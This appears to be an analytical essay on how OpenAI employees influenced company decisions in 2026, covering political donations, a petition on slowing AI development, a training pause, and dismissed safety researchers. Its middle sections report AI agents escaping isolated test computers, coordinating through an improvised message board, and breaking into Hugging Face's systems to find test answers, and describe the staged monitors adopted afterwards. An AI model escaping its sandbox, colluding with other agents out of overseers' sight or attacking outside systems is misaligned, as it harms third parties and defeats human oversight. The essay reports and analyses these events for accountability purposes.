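Suppose 40 researchers dislike the donations, and this raises each one's chance of leaving in the next year from 10% to 15%. OpenAI should then expect to lose six instead of four. If the two extra people understand how to train a frontier model, the company may need many months to replace them, and a competitor gets their help in the meantime. If 40 office managers were equally annoyed, OpenAI would also expect to lose two more, but it could probably replace them within weeks, and Anthropic would gain very little by hiring them.

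These numbers are invented, but top researchers are scarce. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition in 2025 had pushed pay for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Replacing one of them could therefore cost OpenAI more than Brockman's entire second donation. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

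Staff could also plausibly leave for Anthropic. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) notes that several former OpenAI staff had already moved there by July. A researcher upset by Brockman's politics would find nearly the opposite politics at Anthropic, since Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a group on the other side of the same elections.

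The people who said researchers might leave were protected because they were making a forecast about colleagues, so they didn't have to threaten to resign or be held to a threat later. Kwon could see from the 24 reactions that others shared the worry. But adding a reaction takes almost no effort, and 24 is very few compared with the 700 employees who threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft in 2023. The reactions would matter much more if several came from people OpenAI could hardly do without.

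Safety researchers may not have this bargaining power on their own. The highest pay goes to people who can make models more capable, and the departures of 2024 did not bring back the Superalignment team. Safety staff probably have more leverage when the researchers who build the models share their objection. Those researchers could join this dispute more easily than the one about compute, because anyone on any team could oppose Brockman's donations without hurting their own project.

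### The employees' own donations

In July, WIRED reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of that. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable.

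Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores and $28,000 directly to three candidates, according to Fearn. Federal records show that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to those three candidates. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC.

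Together, the seven employees gave Guardrails Alliance less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given Leading the Future. But the employees' job titles made the donations newsworthy, because a reader who knows nothing about AI policy can understand that a company's safety researchers are donating to oppose its president.

OpenAI's rule that employees may take part in politics in a personal capacity protected both Brockman and Cerón Uribe. If the company had ordered Brockman to stop, it would have found it harder to explain why Cerón Uribe could carry on. Bruce Freed, who runs a nonprofit that monitors corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should still consider the damage an executive's personal donations can do when they overlap with the company's interests.

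Several of the named critics were safety staff. HRKatha's *OpenAI employees back rival AI policy group, highlighting differing views within workforce* (2026) identified Gabriel Wu as a safety researcher and Wolfe and Julie Steele as alignment researchers. Each gave $5,000. Cerón Uribe also worked on safety, though his title was more general. Jain was a technical researcher and is not known to have worked on safety. The other three donors were unnamed when the story appeared, and Slack reactions don't show people's jobs. It is therefore safer to call this a staff objection in which safety researchers were prominent than a campaign by the safety teams.

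Wolfe welcomed OpenAI's statement in June but appeared among the donors in July. The company's promise that Leading the Future did not speak for it did not satisfy him, at least.

### What changed Brockman's mind

A person familiar with the decision said that staff pressure was part of it and that Brockman also had concerns of his own. Brockman's message supports the claim about staff pressure, because he said he felt terrible about the distraction for employees. But he was writing to the people he wanted to calm, so he had good reason to sound as if he had listened.

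The dates suggest his own doubts mattered too. He had already missed the first-quarter deadline at the end of March, two months before Kwon's preview and before the meeting with Lehane. He told the Wall Street Journal in May that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He may just have been late with the money, but it is at least as likely that he was already hesitating when staff put pressure on him.

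The New York Times linked the reversal to a wider public backlash. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) described how association with Leading the Future had become almost poisonous to candidates. Much of Yildirim's evidence came too late to explain a decision Brockman had announced to staff by 11 June. Politico's story calling the group the "Death Star" of AI politics appeared in July, and more than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to reject its money around September. But the bad publicity about influencers and fake journalists came before his message. The later backlash probably helps explain why he didn't resume giving.

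Leading the Future also needed Brockman less by then. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had put in another $25 million by April, which left the group with over $51 million on hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Brockman could stop donating without causing its collapse. Stopping also saved him $25 million, so he gave up little by making this concession to his staff.

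Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to the reversal. That is probably right, but the employees' donations to Guardrails contributed little, because they became public a month after Brockman's message. Semafor's headline, that employees "forced" him to back down, is too strong, because there is no good evidence that he would have paid without pressure from staff. That pressure very probably led him to tell them in June that he was stopping, and it may have been the deciding factor in his choice to stop.

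The reversal still had a noticeable effect on Leading the Future's funding. The group reported $75.8 million in receipts by the end of June, and a second $25 million would have raised that total by about a third. Even without that money, the group spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections.

Obsolete, a newsletter that Lovely also writes, argues that OpenAI's leaders distanced the company from the super PAC mainly so that scarce researchers would not feel responsible for the super PAC's tactics. On this view, the researchers' leverage led to the June statement, which changed how they felt about the campaign but left the campaign itself unchanged.

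OpenAI's own lobbying did change, however. Earlier in the spring it had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees said they were disappointed, it dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It later backed a California bill on independent audits at the last minute. Employees told Curi they had helped push the company towards working with lawmakers, while a spokesperson said the company's positions ultimately depended on how quickly the technology was advancing.

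A source close to the Trump administration, who had no obvious wish to flatter OpenAI's researchers, complained to Curi that they had "neutered" the company as a force in policy. But Curi also found that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it, which would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction. The staff's influence on OpenAI's lobbying is therefore harder to isolate than their influence on Brockman. It could matter more, though, because a state law would still bind OpenAI after the researchers who argued for it had left.

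## The 2026 petition on the pace of AI development and OpenAI's pause in training

In June 2026, some of OpenAI's unreleased models were finding ways around the controls on its research computers. In July, the models broke into another company's systems. Within six weeks of the break-in, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help make a slowdown in AI development possible, and OpenAI had halted part of its training over safety concerns for the first time. The dates suggest that the halt was mostly a response to the break-in rather than to the petition.

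### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack by giving them hard security puzzles on isolated computers. It switches off many of the usual protections to see the most a model could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, copies of a model that work on tasks on their own, escaped the isolated computers and reached the internet. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the puzzles' answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

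These agents were supposed to work independently, but agents had been leaving one another notes on an internal service since May. They also rarely gave up. The test had 898 puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the puzzles mentioned in the notes during the break-in were among those 198. This effort did not raise the agents' scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

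In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity crashed the internal service in early July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The security team rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and within three days agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

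OpenAI has not said whether the team raised an alarm that nobody passed on or thought the notes were merely curious. Either way, the people handling the outage did not have the relevant fact, although someone else at the company did. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

The incident may have surprised the public more than the staff. In a letter to Altman, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". He also cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts by June. OpenAI (2026) had said in late July that its review so far had found nothing else as severe as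 the Hugging Face break-in.

### A petition that asked no company to stop

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for coordinating a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

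One such tool might check whether a rival has stopped a training run. Without it, a company that agreed to slow down would have to take its competitors' word that they had slowed down too.

The petition's website listed 1,171 signatories, of whom 394, about a third, worked at OpenAI. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure on 29 July, so the total was probably still changing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later rather than a pause now.

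Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down, but that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had become chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

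People who ran these companies' research also signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan of Google. As at Anthropic, some signatories had the final say over their own company's models. OpenAI's September guidelines would soon give Pachocki even more formal authority over training by letting the chief scientist veto a run.

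Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Altman and Pachocki had already asked in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. OpenAI researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July were agreeing with their chief executive's published position, so it is hard to describe the petition as staff putting pressure on their leaders.

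The other signatures still showed Pachocki that hundreds of colleagues had at least some sympathy for slowing down. That was useful to know, because a chief scientist who wants to delay a training run has to worry about how the people working on it will react. But his own signature made it safer for junior staff to sign, so the 394 signatures were much weaker evidence of discontent than they would have been if management had opposed the petition.

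### What OpenAI halted in August

OpenAI had begun stopping work before the petition appeared. According to its August account of the pause, the company immediately responded to the incident by halting research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume. OpenAI staff described this publicly on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that one of them, Michael Dalton, said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

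The next night, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, was doing so well on hacking tests that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

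On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the largest step, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. During the halt it secured its own research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued, and the company moved some staff to security, safety and alignment.

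OpenAI also greatly expanded its monitoring. Before July it had watched many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not the hacking tests in which the break-in began. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that gave tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. It monitored every use of Astra that involved tools.

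The new system works in stages, somewhat like Google DeepMind's monitor for Gemini. Detectors that use little compute pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more. OpenAI estimated that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Monitoring takes compute equal to about 20% of the computation being monitored, not 20% of all OpenAI's chips, so the figure isn't comparable to the 20% that the company once promised the Superalignment team. Still, OpenAI had usually refused that team's requests for more compute, whereas within about a month of the break-in it agreed to keep using a large amount of compute for monitoring.

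According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. If the hold began no earlier than the alarm on 19 July, it lasted at most 40 days. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it would slow development, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

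OpenAI had some evidence that the pause had been useful. It built a test from the hardest puzzles in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual protections, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol, and a model may behave better on a test that resembles a famous failure.

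### The safety framework's part in the pause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could plausibly explain the pause, because it requires stronger safeguards during development once a model is classified as Critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the framework as a commitment to stop until the company had worked out those safeguards.

The rule for Critical models did not yet apply when the two-week halt began. OpenAI has not given the halt's exact dates, but on 18 August it described the halt as already completed, so it must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, though early test results may have worried people a few days before. In *Path to Astra*, the company placed the halt after the Hugging Face incident.

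The framework explains the later decisions much better, including the restrictions of 7 August and the time OpenAI spent preparing Astra for release. OpenAI still used some judgement in applying it, acting when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was confident that Astra had reached it. A company looking for a way around its rules could have continued training as before and spent those weeks running more tests.

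The framework had been less effective before July. OpenAI had treated models as "High" for hacking ability since February, and at that level it was supposed to have protections against a model behaving deceptively during heavy internal use. Four days after the company's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned whether it had properly put those protections in place. If their doubts were justified, OpenAI had not fully followed its own written rule against roughly this kind of accident.

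Anthropic offers a rough comparison. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems that summer, though only after staff had accidentally given them internet access. It had dropped its own commitment to pause in February, and on 14 August it said that it did not need one if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that for a few days OpenAI, which had a rule on pausing, had paused and Anthropic had not. Anthropic still announced a pause in some of its own training by the end of the month, so the lack of a rule may have delayed its decision but did not prevent it.

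### How much staff pressure mattered

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. The company had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. These departures gave executives good reason to worry in August that others might follow.

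Freedman did not work at OpenAI, though, and the departures alone don't show why these people left. A threat to leave works best when managers know what would make people stay, and the signatories had not asked for a pause. On 18 August, Altman went beyond what they had requested. He wrote that the entire field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The signatories had called for government help because they thought companies were under too much pressure to take such a step on their own.

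The timing also makes it less likely that the petition caused the halts. The first halts came immediately after the incident, before the petition appeared on 28 July. OpenAI has not published the dates of the two-week halt, so it could have started shortly after the petition, but by then the company was already stopping and restarting research projects one by one.

There is better evidence that staff influenced the decision by reporting what they saw. According to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026), researchers flagged further safety anomalies shortly after the break-in, during a training run for a new model that OpenAI expected to be its biggest advance yet, and the company's leaders paused the run. The article is a brief secondhand account, so the details deserve some caution, but it is consistent with OpenAI's decision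 to keep its largest run on hold for longer than the others.

If the account is right, OpenAI's staff noticed worrying behaviour twice within about three months. Their observation in late May did not change what the company's leaders did, but a similar report after the break-in helped to stop the company's most ambitious training run. The researchers had no more formal authority in August than in May, but by then executives had seen from a breach of another company's systems what such anomalies could lead to. The May team may have described its finding less urgently, or to the wrong person, but the break-in very likely affected how leaders received the later warning.

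The incident also seems to have changed what researchers believed. Dan Shipper, whose company Every writes about AI, told Axios that the researchers were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

OpenAI gave a slightly different account on 18 August, when it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had probably been planning some of them, and Astra would have forced it to adopt others anyway. But the company had a motive to present the changes as foresight, and both the dates and its later statements link the halt to the incident. Without the break-in, OpenAI would probably still have restricted its work on Astra in August. It is much less likely that it would have stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models at least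 two days before it knew that Astra might be Critical.

### The suspicion that the pause was publicity

Many people online did not believe OpenAI's explanation. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that some commenters dismissed the pause as fashionable marketing. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders could not tell the difference. They also asked what evidence outsiders would ever see that OpenAI's systems were now secure.

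OpenAI had commercial reasons to look careful. Like Anthropic, it was preparing to go public and had to persuade governments that its models did not pose unacceptable risks. The pause also disrupted OpenAI's work less than the headlines implied. The two-week halt was over by the time OpenAI disclosed it, and Altman said that the next model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

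Other commercial pressures weighed against a pause. Yicai cited reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had reported second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed that OpenAI was falling behind. They wanted faster growth, and a pause would delay the models that were meant to provide it.

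Publicity explains how OpenAI described the halt better than it explains the halt itself. The company said it was "pacing model development", which echoed the title of the July petition and made an emergency repair sound like a policy. But it had already stopped projects in July, before it had anything flattering to announce. The theory that OpenAI was hiding a disappointing run is harder to rule out. Astra was plainly a strong model, but the large run on hold was for future versions, and nobody outside the company can see how that run was going.

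Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, had no obvious reason to flatter him, and she called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that a company takes as long as it needs to meet a reasonable standard of safety. By that measure, a 40-day pause could be ample or far too short, and outsiders would need OpenAI's test results from the restarted run to know which.

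Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI who had signed the petition, was also pleased. After the announcement on 7 August he wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. An employee's praise for his employer is weaker evidence than a critic's, but colleagues could have contradicted him if the restrictions had not been put into practice.

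### Altman's remarks to staff in September

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki published the essay in which he discussed its monitorability. He also wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had common safety standards. Two days later Jacob Coxon's resignation post began to spread, and it drew more than 150 million views.

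That same week, Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might slow its development of the most advanced AI, perhaps together with other companies, though he warned that some competitors might refuse. Bloomberg reported the remarks on 11 September. OpenAI declined to comment, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng.

Staff concern very probably affected when Altman said this. He was speaking to employees who had just watched a former colleague's warning reach a vast audience, and their chief scientist had published a similar one. It is less clear that staff concern changed his opinion, because he had supported an international ability to slow down since June and said in July that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials.

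He also promised less than he had in August, when he said that OpenAI would act alone until the industry agreed on standards. In September, less than two weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, he described a possible slowdown that might depend on rivals. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that an industry-wide agreement could also face antitrust challenges. Competition law generally restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products, so companies might need a government's permission to slow down together. This makes the July petition more practical than its mild wording suggests.

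OpenAI was also short of computing capacity at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. Slower research could free some chips for those customers. Nobody has shown that this influenced Altman, but it means OpenAI would give up a little less by slowing down than it appears.

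### Doubts about the strongest models in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

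Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models only for internal use. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the issue feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety.

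Two dozen sources are enough to show that there was a serious argument, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees were on each side. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The complaint about executives seems to conflict with the claim by Anthropic's Samuel Marks that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. Both may be right, because an executive can be very worried about AI and still approve a release that a junior researcher would refuse.

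OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the company's delay in pretraining a recent model and said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Neither spokesperson disputed that the employees were worried, and neither committed their company to withholding any particular model from the public.

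Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the events of July support this claim. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only. If OpenAI staff had won a promise in June that the model would never go on sale, the promise would not have changed the company's plans, and the agents would still have had access to the same research computers.

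## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that they had followed the norms of the time and that the company was punishing conduct it had recently encouraged.

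None of the three is known to have had a vote on a launch or a training run. They had influence because executives trusted them and outside researchers talked to them. Much of the dispute is about whether they were allowed to have those conversations.

### Jobs that depended on unwritten permission

Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work in an open letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. Korbak had joined the company to study chain-of-thought monitorability and co-written its safety strategy. After the break-in, he became the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate alongside Redwood Research.

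The investigators needed someone like him to explain what they were seeing. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the model involved, and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. A staff member who explains a log entry to outsiders in that position has to decide on the spot how much to say. Rules for answering follow-up questions are much harder to write than rules for handing over documents, and according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation.

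Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment and coordinated the talks between companies about keeping models' reasoning readable. Researchers at rival companies have little reason to discuss a shared limit with someone who can't say anything about his own company's models. According to the letter, he kept his managers and senior executives informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

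Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases. The letter credits her with coining "pacing", the term that the July petition popularized. She also had access to an executive's email, an unusual degree of trust in someone without formal authority. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting and later dismissed her because of it.

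Nobody has published any written guidance to the three about what they could say to METR or to a counterpart at Anthropic. If their account is right, they had mostly tacit permission from managers who knew about the conversations and did not object.

### What each side says

OpenAI has explained the dismissals publicly only in general terms, without naming a policy, a document or a date. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement of 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

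Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing.

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was being dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing. He called the stated reason a pretext and wrote that OpenAI had dismissed all three employees for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

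Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing the executive's email, which did not involve outsiders. By her account, she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

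The three denied leaking the Astra story. They also said they had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

### How far the evidence goes

Korbak's job as METR's contact is well established, since Forlini describes it too. OpenAI's statement to NPR also slightly supports his account of the meeting. The company said that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). This implies that their work with the group was part of the complaint, as Korbak and Balesni had said, but it doesn't show whether they did anything wrong.

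Nearly everything else comes from only one side, though much of it should be easy to check. Wang's requests to IT and her message to the executive would have left timestamped records, and METR should have copies of whatever Korbak wrote to it. METR declined to comment, which is weak evidence for either side, because an evaluator that depends on OpenAI for access has good reason to stay out of a dispute about OpenAI's staff.

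OpenAI has some good reasons for saying so little in public. Employers seldom discuss individual dismissals, partly because former employees can sue, and OpenAI might have to disclose confidential information to explain these. But it could privately send Korbak a list of the messages at issue without telling him anything he hadn't already written or read. If OpenAI really gave him no details, he can't defend himself against the charge, and his former colleagues can't learn from his case.

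Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, made a similar criticism. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he thought that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that it mattered a great deal what kind of information OpenAI meant. His criticism is more persuasive than a friend's would be, because he disagreed with Korbak and Wang about making readable reasoning a principle and had no obvious wish to help the three.

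The differences between the three reasons fit both accounts. A company that wanted to get rid of three awkward employees might look for anything it could use against each of them. But an honest investigation into leaks might also start with the people who talked to outsiders most, read their messages, and find several unrelated violations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported secondhand that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, but did not indicate how serious any such disclosure was.

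OpenAI probably found conduct that broke the wording of some policy, since it has repeatedly said it did and would be taking a large legal risk if it had no evidence of a violation. It is much less clear that anyone at the company had applied that policy to this kind of work before. The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed the three because they were outspoken about safety.

### The promise to outside evaluators

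The letter made three recommendations. On 7 October, before the letter became public, an unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI repeated its agreement publicly two days later.

The three first asked OpenAI to keep a promise that Altman had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. The promise may have been a little looser than Anthropic's. The letter describes the access Altman offered as ongoing, but Charnock and colleagues, writing that month, said only Anthropic's chief executive had committed to an ongoing arrangement.

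OpenAI kept working with METR. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire to work inside OpenAI, each within an agreed scope. Redwood, METR's partner in the Hugging Face investigation, was not included. The four organisations publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

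These terms are weaker on redaction, an important point, than those Charnock and colleagues had recommended. They wanted companies to have only a narrow right to redact, and evaluators to say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. "Confidential information" could cover most of what an assessor sees at an AI company, so the effect of these terms depends largely on how OpenAI uses its right to redact.

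Delaying publication could matter just as much. Suppose an assessor finds in February that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of sabotage, and the company plans to release a model in March. If the assessor agrees to wait eight weeks before publishing, outsiders will read the finding only after the launch. OpenAI can request a delay but can't require one, so the assessor can refuse, but refusing is harder for an organisation that hopes to renew its access.

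The November agreements still implemented much of the first recommendation. The letter probably contributed only a little to this, because Altman had made the promise before the dismissals and Anthropic had announced its own arrangement with METR in October. But after the letter, ending the work with METR would have seemed to prove the three employees right.

### The other two recommendations

The second recommendation was stricter than anything OpenAI had promised. The company had said in Astra's system card it would not let monitoring degrade beyond an unspecified limit. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wanted OpenAI and its competitors to reject any development that reduced monitorability further, as long as the companies relied on it for safety.

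OpenAI said it agreed, but there is no clear sign that it had turned this agreement into a test or a number by early December. It had also dismissed the researcher investigating why Astra was harder to monitor and the one coordinating the talks with other companies. Other people can take over both jobs, but a new coordinator would need time to build the same relationships and might be warier of using them.

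Their third recommendation was that OpenAI publicly reaffirm its open culture and set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The research leader's memo partly addressed the first part by assuring staff that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns", but it did not specify what researchers could say to METR. The agreements with the four organisations may help, because they give staff outside contacts approved by the company. It is not clear that they cover conversations with people at Anthropic or Redwood, and OpenAI is not known to have published rules that do.

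### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, David Robinson explained in the Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company, in rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

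His departure was probably not a protest against the dismissals, despite the timing. He gave other reasons, and a magazine essay usually takes longer than two days to write and edit. But he had probably decided to leave fairly recently. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed Chinese summary of the essay by 华尔街见闻, notes that he was still advertising for a safety transparency editor on 10 September.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more powerful. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants, with several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had practical experience keeping aircraft or reactors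 safe.

He also described a failure that happened after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards. The monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run, but the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI announced a 30-minute limit on checking such alarms. If that limit applied here, staff took five times as long as it allowed.

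OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, noted that OpenAI had shelved an Astra launch that week because the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is good evidence that the tests could stop a release, but it doesn't answer Robinson's objection to relying on staff who are always in a hurry.

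Some readers answered him by demanding that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they have sold. The demand is reasonable, though staff who stay and defend the company also own shares.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He is credible on this point because he was playing down the value of the kind of document he had spent years writing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were asking OpenAI for a clearer rule about outside contacts, which is compatible with Robinson's view. Although a written rule can't give a launch team more time to think, it can protect an employee who has followed it if a manager later changes his mind.

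### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had previously dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the Superalignment team. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

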